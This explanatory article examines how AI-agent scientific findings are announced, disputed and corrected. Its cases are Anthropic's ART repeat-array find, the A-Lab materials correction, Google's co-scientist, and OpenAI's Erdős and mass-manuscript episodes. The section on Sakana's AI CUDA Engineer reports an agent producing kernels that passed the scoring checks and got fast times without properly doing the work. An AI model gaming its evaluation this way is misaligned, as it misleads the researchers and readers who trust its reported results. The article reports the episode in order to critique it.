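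The agents drew attention to a partner gene and an array beside the enzyme's gene. The partner gene codes for a protein of unknown function. The array is a row of evenly spaced repeats in DNA that doesn't code for protein. Each unit of the array is about 200 DNA letters long, and an array has between 3 and 21 copies of the repeat. Anthropic named the combination ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

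The array looks like part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool. A CRISPR array stores short sequences between its repeats. The cell copies these sequences into RNA guides, and each guide leads a cutting enzyme to matching DNA. CRISPR is programmable because researchers can choose where the enzyme cuts by supplying a new guide. ART arrays lack the cas genes that accompany CRISPR arrays and code for the cutting machinery.

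### What the agents did and what people did

Anthropic's scientists wrote one brief for agents running Claude Mythos 5, which was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review.

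ART came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had a similar layout and looked for earlier papers. This is better practice than Ríos-García and colleagues saw in most of the agent records they studied, where agents often stated a hypothesis and never tested it.

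People took a larger part in the work after the search. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the preprint's description of a second phase, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Human scientists did all the laboratory work in Anthropic's own lab, whereas two outside laboratories had tested Claude's protein binders. The preprint's six authors all have an Anthropic affiliation.

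The agents filed 19 reports, and the announcement is about one of them. That selection has little bearing on whether the ART pattern exists, but it matters for judging how well agents choose leads. The agents chose well if most of the other 18 reports were also sound, but if ART was the only good one, people did much of the choosing.

### What the evidence supports

The announcement and the discussion around it contain five statements of increasing strength.

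| Statement | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and an array of repeats | The DNA sequences themselves | Well supported |
| Phages copy the array into distinct short RNAs | RNA measurements, including published data from a *Staphylococcus* phage | Supported for the phage studied |
| The enzyme is active | None | Not shown |
| The system is programmable, as CRISPR is | Resemblance to a few known systems | Hypothesis |
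| The system has a use | None | Unknown |

Trying 200 variants can produce a high benchmark score by luck, but searching 200,000 clusters could not have produced this array by luck. If the repeat is 20 letters long, a random stretch of that length matches it about once in a trillion tries (4²⁰), and even the shortest array needs two such matches at the right spacing. The pattern is real, but whether it matters is less certain, because copying errors often duplicate stretches of DNA, and the resulting repeats need not do anything.

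Two findings about the array's RNA suggest that the phage uses it for something, which makes it less likely that the repeats have no function. In the *Staphylococcus* phage, this RNA made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A jumbo phage has at least 200,000 letters of DNA, so even a 21-unit array would fill only about 2% of the genome. The phage therefore makes roughly four times as much of this RNA as it would if it copied all its DNA equally. The RNA also appears as separate units, not one long strand. However, abundant RNA can also be a by-product of a highly active neighbouring gene.

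In their abstract, Yoon and colleagues go further and suggest an enzyme "directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs". This is a reasonable hypothesis, and they word it as a suggestion. But they state that they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and the RNAs can direct the enzyme only if it is active.

Research on another bacterial reverse transcriptase shows what evidence of activity looks like. In 2024, the biotechnology news outlet GEN described how a team in Samuel Sternberg's laboratory worked out what a defence system from *Klebsiella* bacteria does. The team showed that the enzyme binds to an RNA encoded beside its own gene and copies it into DNA. Phage infection increased the amount of this DNA and caused the bacterium to make the second strand. The copies were many repeats joined end to end, which form a new gene that stops the cell from growing.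 All of this would have been hard to guess from the arrangement of the genes, which is a good reason not to guess ART's function from its array.

For ART, the equivalent experiment would test infected cells for DNA copies of the array's RNAs. It would need a control phage whose reverse transcriptase has a disabling mutation, since other enzymes can make DNA. If the copies appear with the normal enzyme but not with the disabled one, the enzyme is active and works on the array.

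The argument that ART is programmable relies on an analogy with similar systems. *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that ART's features had been found together in only a handful of other systems, "all of which are programmable". If the handful is five, all five would be programmable about one time in 20 even if only 55% of such systems were, so the true rate could be well below 100%. The known systems are also not a random sample, because biologists study a system harder, and understand it sooner, when it looks useful. The analogy is a good reason to test whether changing the sequence of one unit in the array makes the system act on a different target.

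Nobody has offered evidence for the last statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system's "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear.

### From the preprint to the headline

Anthropic disclosed nearly all of these limits. A reader's impression still depends heavily on which sentence they see.

| Where | What was found | How autonomous the work was |
|---|---|---|
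| Headline of the post | "a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats" | "Claude discovers" |
| Text of the post | A system whose function is unknown | "only high-level direction from our scientists" |
| Title of the preprint | "reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays" | "Autonomous AI agents discover" |
| Text of the preprint | An enzyme that the team has "not shown" to be active | A search "without human intervention", then analysis that people directed |
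| Amodei's remarks | A system of unclear utility | "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude" |

The wording is strongest in the headline and title and weakest in the body of the preprint, which few people read. The preprint's title is also slightly wrong about what was new. Earlier studies had identified the underlying reverse transcriptase, so the agents' contribution was the array and the partner gene. Yoon and colleagues end their abstract more carefully, concluding that language models can "initiate biological discoveries".

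In its post, Anthropic used a stronger verb for ART than for CRISPR at the same stage. It wrote that the CRISPR repeats were "first noticed" in bacterial DNA, but that ART was "discovered".

"CRISPR-like" is somewhat like "enhancer contact module" in the invented example, because it can suggest a function that hasn't been shown. Anthropic used it for the repeats, and it describes their layout accurately, but most readers know CRISPR as a gene-editing tool and will think of that. The name ART is much better because it means only that the enzyme has an array beside it.

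The claims about autonomy are mostly accurate for the search but less accurate for the project as a whole. People chose the enzyme family and the database, reviewed the reports, directed the second round of analysis and ran the experiments. Some expertise may also have entered earlier, through Claude's training, since Anthropic describes a single team whose work ranges from training Claude in biology to doing the experiments. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) reports that he also noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

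"Grunt work" somewhat understates what the agents did. As Yoon and colleagues point out, a conventional search program sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities nobody anticipated. The agents' brief was to find new reverse transcriptase systems, and an agent decided on its own that the repeats next to one of them were worth following up. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London also considers this a real change in what agents can do. The agents found the array without help, in a search that experts had set up.

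News outlets reported the claim differently. Reuters' headline, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), is more cautious than Anthropic's own. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reported that the enzyme system's function and usefulness were unclear but called the work a major advancement because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own. The phrase "Something Humans Had Missed" in Manney's title turned out to be the riskiest wording of the three.

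Anthropic edited its post on October 7. The summary attached to the page now describes "an enzyme system whose function is still unknown", but the headline has not changed. A headline that fits the evidence would be "AI agents find a repeat array of unknown function beside a known viral enzyme".

### Why the model noticed the repeats

Yoon and colleagues also make a claim about the model's mechanism. They write that session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by examining the DNA directly, and that this behaviour is "attributable to specific Mythos 5 internal signals that respond to repeated DNA".

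The order of events in the transcripts can show whether the agent found the repeats by examining the DNA directly. If the raw sequence appears first, then the agent's remark, and then a count by software, the agent noticed the repeats itself. If a repeat-finding program ran first, the agent was passing on the program's output. The phrase "by eye" doesn't distinguish these cases, since a language model reads the sequence as text.

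The part about internal signals, which are patterns of activity inside the neural network, is harder to establish. A signal may respond to repeated DNA without causing the agent to mention it, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. To justify "attributable", researchers would need to suppress the signals while the model reads the same DNA. If the claim is right, the model should stop reporting the repeats but still identify the genes around them, and suppressing an equal number of other signals should not have this effect. Researchers could also boost the signals while the model reads DNA without repeats, and check whether it reports repeats anyway.

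The test is feasible, since interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, run experiments like this fairly often. The abstract mentions that the signals respond to repeats but doesn't mention an intervention. Readers should check the methods for one before accepting the causal wording.

Even a successful intervention would not show what ART does in a phage, or whether the signals are specific to DNA. Language models have components that detect repeated text of any kind, so the same signals might also respond to a repeated line of a poem. If they did, Yoon and colleagues' claim would still be true, but it would describe a general ability to detect repetition rather than anything the model had learned about DNA.

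### Who saw the repeats first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in jumbo phages in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago," he said, but the team had not published its findings. The Irish Times republished the New York Times story as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

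However, the team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre, who has stopped using Claude, worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. He later told CNN that his work and Anthropic's were "essentially the same finding", but that he was not alleging that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

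Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It also denied training Claude on any user transcripts and said its molecular biology team has no access to them.

Anthropic's reply was about published work, so it doesn't contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. But the reply supports a weaker claim than the one in the post, where Anthropic wrote that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner protein. A literature search can show who published first but not who noticed first, and if Mestre's account is accurate, the post is wrong on that point. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and UCSF, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems", which makes Mestre's account more believable, although researchers could know about the enzymes without knowing about the arrays. Amodei acknowledged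 that a Stanford team had earlier found a system "in some ways similar" to ART.

The most ordinary explanation for the match is that two groups looked at the same kind of data and saw the same thing, which happens often in science, especially when the pattern is obvious once someone looks. People at Anthropic could also have heard, through informal talk in a small field, that reverse transcriptases in phages were worth searching. The most serious possibility is that Mestre's material reached the model. His use of Claude is weak evidence for this by itself, because many biologists use Claude.

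Some checks would help separate these explanations. Mestre could release dated drafts and analyses, which would establish what his team knew and when. Anthropic could publish the full brief and the transcripts of the sessions that led to ART. With Mestre's consent, an outside auditor could search the training data for distinctive phrases from his drafts, such as "jumbotron". Researchers could also give the model invented phage genomes with invented arrays. If the model detects those arrays as readily as it did ART, it did not need Mestre's work to find ART, though it may still have used that work.

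Researchers have also used unpublished work deliberately, as a test. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, biologists asked an AI system how certain pieces of DNA that travel inside virus shells spread between bacterial species. They had already confirmed the answer in the laboratory but not published it. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA hijacks the tails of different phages. Because the biologists had recorded their answer beforehand, nobody had to argue about who found it first. In the ART case, the comparison began only after the announcement, and one side's evidence is still private.

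Anthropic's team posted the preprint on bioRxiv on October 11. When Recul reviewed the dispute on October 16, outsiders still could not compare Mestre's evidence with Anthropic's. Mestre's group does not seem to have published an account since then, and no independent test of the enzyme seems to have appeared.

By convention, priority goes to whoever publishes first, so Anthropic gets credit for describing ART publicly. Authors are also expected to acknowledge earlier unpublished work once they learn of it and can confirm it. If Mestre's records confirm his account, a sentence in the next version of the preprint would correct the claim to have noticed the array first. His account also makes the finding more credible, because a second group would have seen the same repeats.

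### When a pattern counts as a discovery

Many biologists objected to the word "discovery" rather than to the data. Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high bar now, so that people appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

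Other scientists raised similar points with CNN. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results "don't demonstrate gene editing or provide a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening". Sudre, who was more favourable about the agents, said most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into knowledge that someone can use.

Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, one of the pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, read the preprint and said the finding was "genuinely intriguing" and "merits further investigation". Anthropic quoted him in its post, and companies pick favourable comments, but Zhang is well placed to judge which odd arrays deserve attention. He praised the finding as a lead, which is compatible with everything Harrington wrote.

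The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Japanese researchers described the repeats in 1987, in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but did not know what they were for. Twenty years later, an experiment showed that the repeats give bacteria immunity to phages, and five years after that, researchers turned the system into a programmable cutting tool. Harrington is right that the later steps were harder and mattered more. But biologists still credit the 1987 team with finding the repeats, which would not qualify as a discovery under a standard that counted only function.

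The argument is easier to settle if the claim is specific about what was discovered. As far as the published record shows, Anthropic's agents discovered an array of repeats and a partner gene beside a known enzyme. That is a discovery about DNA sequences, and sifting 200,000 clusters to reach it was legitimate scientific work. Calling it "a novel enzyme system" claims more, because it implies that the parts work together, and the main evidence for that is that they lie side by side. Neighbouring genes in phages and bacteria often work together, so the inference is plausible. It will become a finding when someone shows that the enzyme copies the array's RNAs, or that the phage does worse without them.

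## How agent-generated findings have been qualified, corrected or withdrawn

Anthropic kept the headline of its ART post. Other teams have had to change more after outsiders showed that a "novel" material was probably a known one or that an "open" problem had a published solution. Part of the original claim survived in each case below.

### The A-Lab's "novel" materials

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes powders, heats them and uses software to identify what it has made. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, 2023) that the laboratory made 41 of its 58 target compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

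The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. The regularly spaced atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays, producing peaks at particular angles, and the software compares these peaks with the ones expected from the target. A target may contain two metals that alternate in a fixed order, while a disordered version of the same compound has them distributed at random over the same positions. The main peaks of the two versions are nearly identical. The ordered version usually has a few extra peaks, but they are often weak, especially when the two metals have similar numbers of electrons. A diffraction pattern can therefore fit the target well even when the powder is the disordered version, which chemists may have made decades ago.

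In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reanalysed the A-Lab's diffraction patterns and found that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They did not need a laboratory for this because the patterns were available to check.

One of them, the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London, had already posted an analysis on X. Gerbrand Ceder, whose group ran the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World, he also wrote that a human could surely do "a higher-quality refinement", but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. That is a fair defence of the automation, but it doesn't justify the word "novel", because whether a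 material is new doesn't depend on who or what analysed it.

*Nature* published a correction on January 19, 2026. The *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues made these changes:

- The title now has "inorganic materials" where it had "novel materials".
- The text explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".
- The count of successes leaves out four compounds whose presence the X-ray data could not settle.
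- The authors removed one more compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the platform's training data by mistake. It was therefore not new even to the platform.

The last two changes lower the result from 41 of 58 to 36 of 57, or 63%. The authors reanalysed the patterns by hand, reviewers checked the new analysis, and an annotated copy of the paper shows every change to the text.

The correction is thorough but lenient about the novelty claim. It calls the claim "subject to misinterpretation", but most readers of a paper with "novel materials" in its title would take that to mean new to science. The correction confirms 36 of the platform's identifications, which leaves open a disagreement with Leeman and colleagues, who thought that most of the products were not the predicted compounds. Its text doesn't mention disorder. Neutron diffraction could settle some of these cases because it is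 usually better at telling neighbouring metals apart.

Leeman and colleagues posted the first version of their critique on January 8, 2024, 40 days after the A-Lab paper appeared online, and the correction came two years later. The robotic laboratory still made a good share of its targets with little human help, which is a useful result.

### Sakana's fast programs

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics processor. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported the company's claim that the agent's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

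Outside users who tried the kernels could not reproduce the gains. TechCrunch's article *Sakana walks back claims* (2025) describes one user who measured a threefold slowdown. If that kernel was among those reported as at least ten times faster, the original measurement was wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, found a bug in the code. He also said the team should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results.

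The scoring was at fault, because a kernel could pass the checks and receive a fast time without properly doing the work. An agent that tries many programs and keeps the fastest will tend to find such a gap, even without any intention to deceive. Sakana wrote that the system had found a way to "cheat", but that word puts the emphasis in the wrong place, since people wrote the scoring program and published the numbers.

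The company otherwise handled the fault well. Within days it published a postmortem, apologised to readers for its oversight, and said it had strengthened the scoring program and was revising the paper and its results. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, judged some of the results impressive and others bogus. Nobody could tell which speed-ups were real without measuring them again, so the company had to withdraw the headline figure of 10 to 100 times, even though some kernels may have been fast.

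Outsiders could find the fault this quickly because Sakana's Robert Tjarko Lange and his co-authors had released the best kernels with the original report, along with a dataset of all the others.

### The co-scientist and the borrowed tails

The claim about Google's AI co-scientist needed narrowing rather than correcting. The system's test question was about cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that are found in bacteria and spread between them. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that cf-PICIs can build their own heads but have no tails, so they can't enter a new cell on their own. Imperial's biologists found that cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated phages, including phages of different species. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so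 taking different tails lets the DNA reach new species of bacteria.

The top hypothesis from Google's AI co-scientist matched a finding that was unpublished at the time. BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* (2025) reported that the hypothesis was unique to the team and had not appeared anywhere else. Live Science ran a similar headline, *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* (2025).

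*Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (New Scientist, 2025) qualified the finding by reporting that the system had been given a 2023 paper from the same laboratory on how these elements steal phage tails. At the time of that paper, the biologists believed that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that the elements also pick up loose tails outside cells. The missing step was therefore much smaller than the question "how do superbugs spread?" suggests. The system may have found it simply by overlooking the limit that had held the biologists back.

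José Penadés, one of the biologists, did not dispute this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said, and the system had put the bits together. According to Horizons' *Large language models*, the system received the team's research question, introduction and list of references. An introduction written by people who already know the answer can reveal much of it, because they include the background that turned out to matter and leave out the rest. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London told the magazine that she wasn't surprised an AI could combine existing information into something new, and called the study "more of a showcase paper".

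To measure how much the 2023 paper contributed, the researchers could run the system many times with and without it and count how often the right hypothesis comes first. They would have to use a language model trained before that paper came out, since a newer one might have learned its contents anyway. They could also run the system with an introduction written by someone who doesn't know the answer, to test how much the original introduction helped.

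No formal correction seems to have followed, and perhaps none was needed. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* already described the system as looking at the available evidence and proposing the hypothesis that the team had reached. The finding about tails rests on laboratory work and is unaffected. The AI combined published results into a hypothesis that matched an unpublished one. That is impressive, but "cracked" is too strong, because the system did none of the experiments that showed the hypothesis to be true.

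### Erdős problems with published solutions

In October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* (2025) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website tracking which Erdős problems are open, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers. Weil deleted his post, and other OpenAI staff deleted or revised theirs and acknowledged the mistake.

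This priority dispute is simpler than the one over ART because anyone could look up the earlier published work. The mistake was to assume that problems listed as open on a website had no published solutions. Finding papers that the site's maintainer had missed is still useful, as mathematicians including Terence Tao said. The claim "GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems listed as open" would have been accurate and probably impressive.

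Deleting the post removed the false claim but also the obvious place to correct it. Screenshots and news stories remained, and readers who followed their links found no explanation for the post's removal.

OpenAI's later announcements came with much better evidence. In May 2026 it announced that a model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, verified the proof. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which every result had a proof that a computer could check.

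OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research problems whose authors already had solutions. PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success* reports that experts thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, and that OpenAI first believed another was correct but later concluded it was wrong.

### Three manuscripts out of 722

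On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

The three withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the release. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and updated a citation. The withdrawn and revised papers total 17, or 2.4% of the release. These percentages count only the problems people had found in the first few days, so they are not error rates, but they give no reason to doubt the release as a whole. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer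 (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider this amount of repair normal for frontier mathematics.

The release is also easy to overstate. Leech and colleagues write in one place that the model claimed to solve 372 out of 4,000 problems, but by their own count OpenAI claims to have solved only 63% of the 372 in full, or about 234. Another 27%, about 100, are solved in special cases. Counting only the full solutions lowers the success rate from about 9% to about 6%, which is still extraordinary for one model working on open problems.

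OpenAI deserves credit for reporting how many problems the model attempted. In the invented example, trying 200 variants inflated the winning score. But a computer-checked proof is no less likely to be valid because the model tried 4,000 problems, so the number attempted matters here only for claims about how capable the model is.

The three withdrawals show how one error can cause trouble when papers depend on each other. The release's solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers uses two other new results from the release. The release also includes a theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which four of its other papers cite. Anyone who finds an error needs to know quickly what else relies on the faulty step. OpenAI keeps a public history file in the repository, and each withdrawn paper comes with an explanation of the gap.

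A group of professional mathematicians objected to the release itself. They called the publication of more than 700 documents at once a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Reading time is part of the practical problem. A specialist who needed a week for each manuscript would take almost 14 years to read them all.

### Checking a proof and checking an explanation

Mathematicians can hand much of that reading to a computer. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A sign error makes some step fail. The check works regardless of why the theorem is interesting or who wrote the proof. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the October results, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised more. The share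 is likely to keep growing because AI can now translate many ordinary proofs into checkable form, a change that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered in November 2026.

The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. For instance, a correct proof about all positive whole numbers would not establish a theorem about all whole numbers. This is often a small job. The formal version of the zeta function theorem is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's shared library, while the paper is 199 pages long. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* likewise separates what a certificate guarantees from what a human reader still has to check.

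The validity of a proof also does not depend on how many failed attempts came before it, whereas a reviewer of an empirical report needs the execution log to find runs that the agent left out. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, which limits what outsiders can say about how the model works but does not affect whether the theorems are true.

Biological explanations are slower to check than proofs because they have to be tested by experiment. To test the hypothesis about borrowed tails, a laboratory has to grow bacteria, isolate the particles, find out where their tails came from and show that the DNA reaches a new species. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* notes that validating a hypothesis can take decades. A failed experiment is also harder to interpret than a failed line of proof, because the hypothesis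 may be wrong or the particles may have broken during purification.

The field isn't the only thing that affects the speed of a correction, as the timings show.

| Case | First public challenge or notice of a fault | Change to the public record |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Within weeks | After nearly 26 months |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Within days | Within days |
| AI co-scientist | Within weeks | No formal correction |
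| Erdős posts | Within days | Within days |
| 722 manuscripts | Within a day | Within a day |

Outsiders challenged the A-Lab paper almost as quickly as the others, because its data were public and the dispute was about how to interpret them. The long delay came afterwards, because the authors disagreed with their critics, reanalysing the patterns took expert work, and a journal had to review the result, whereas a company can change its own website within hours. All five cases were famous, and it might take much longer for anyone to check an ordinary agent-written paper.

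### Biology papers in 2026

No biological finding by an AI agent seems to have been withdrawn in 2026. The only formal correction found concerns CRISPR-GPT, an agent that helps plan gene-editing experiments. The *Publisher Correction* (2026) changes colours in a figure but not the paper's claim. The original key showed CRISPR-GPT in the light purple that the corrected key assigns to GPT-4o, so readers could have mistaken one system's results for the other's. The correction provides little evidence about whether agents' biological claims are correct.

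Claims can also become narrower on the way to publication, without any notice. *Nature* published the papers on the co-scientist and Robin on May 19, 2026. According to Nature Asia, the authors say any treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The abstract of the Robin preprint, which described a "novel" treatment, did not include this caveat.

The lack of withdrawals is weak evidence that the findings are right. Showing that a drug doesn't work in patients, or that a repeat array does nothing, takes years and money, and few laboratories will spend either on refuting a finding from someone else's agent.

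### Choosing between narrowing, correcting and withdrawing

An author who learns of a fault can start by crossing out the faulty statement and everything that depends on it, then rereading the title and abstract.

If the data and analysis are sound and only the wording claims too much, the author should narrow the claim, as with the co-scientist's hypothesis. If a number, a label or a step is wrong but the main claim survives the repair, the paper needs a correction, as the 14 revised manuscripts did. If the main claim depends on a fault that nobody can repair, the author should withdraw the claim, and usually the paper too. OpenAI's spokesperson described much the same rule for the October release, which was to fix errors promptly and withdraw any paper that can't be fixed.

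One paper may need more than one kind of change. The A-Lab team narrowed the meaning of "new", corrected the count of successes and removed five compounds from it. They were right to remove the four inconclusive ones without waiting for proof that the identifications were false, because a count of successes should include only cases the evidence supports.

Readers also need to know when a result is under review, before any decision about it. Sakana posted its notice while it was still revising its results, and said so. A dated note that a result is under review is easy to add, and one would have helped readers of the A-Lab paper during the two years of argument.

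Narrowing a published claim still calls for a visible note. Otherwise people will keep citing the old wording, and those who check the source will find a sentence that doesn't match.

### Naming the affected statements

A correction notice should quote or number each affected statement and give its replacement, because "We have corrected some errors" is of little use to someone who has built on one particular result. If the group in the invented example had posted the agent's first report as a preprint before running any of the later tests, its notice would have listed the corrections below.

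| Statement in the agent's report | What the later tests showed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The variant scored 0.812, up from 0.800 | The number is accurate, but it was the best of 200 on the same genes | Correct: 0.805, up from 0.800, on sealed genes |
| The genes were held-out data | The agent used them to choose the winner | Correct: they were validation data |
| The model predicts gene activity better | True for one cell type, by a small amount | Narrow |
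| The "enhancer contact module" produces the gain | Most of the gain came from the longer input | Withdraw |
| The agent discovered how enhancers find their genes | Nobody measured or disrupted contact | Withdraw |

The last statement is the title claim, so the group should withdraw the preprint, post the rewritten paper as a replacement, and link each to the other. Keeping the old entry and changing the title would also be defensible, since the A-Lab paper was handled similarly. But a narrower version of that paper's main result, a robot that makes compounds, still held, whereas the agent's main result in this example did not hold at all.

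The list should also cover other work. If a second paper used the module because of the first, its authors need to be told directly. If an agent's records link each claim to a run, the system can list every claim that used a faulty run, but someone still has to look for claims that were never linked.

### Updating every public version

Most people who hear about a finding never open the paper, so correcting only the paper leaves most of the false impression in place. The headline is the most important thing to correct, but the group should list everywhere the claim appears, including the preprint page, the code repository, the company's post, individual staff members' posts, and the short summary that search engines and social media display.

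When a paper is corrected, copies of it are easy to overlook. The University of California's repository lists the A-Lab correction as a separate item, but its copy of Szymanski and colleagues' paper still has the old title. The US Department of Energy's record of the paper also has the old title, while the PubMed Central version has the corrected one. A person or an agent searching for evidence could therefore find the paper under either title.

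A social media post that turns out to be false should usually stay up with a correction attached, or be replaced by a new post that repeats the claim and explains what was wrong. If the platform shows the original without the correction, it is better to delete the original and post the explanation separately. The group in the invented example might post the following notice.

> **Correction:** We announced that an AI agent had discovered how enhancers find their genes. Our later tests do not support this. The agent found a model that predicts gene activity slightly better in one cell type, mainly because it takes a longer stretch of DNA as input. We have withdrawn the first paper and posted a replacement.

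The group should send the same text to every outlet that covered the announcement and ask each to change its headline as well as its story. Some will decline or never reply. Hackster, a technology site that had reported Sakana's speed-ups, printed the company's correction and apology above its original article, so readers who follow an old link see the correction first.
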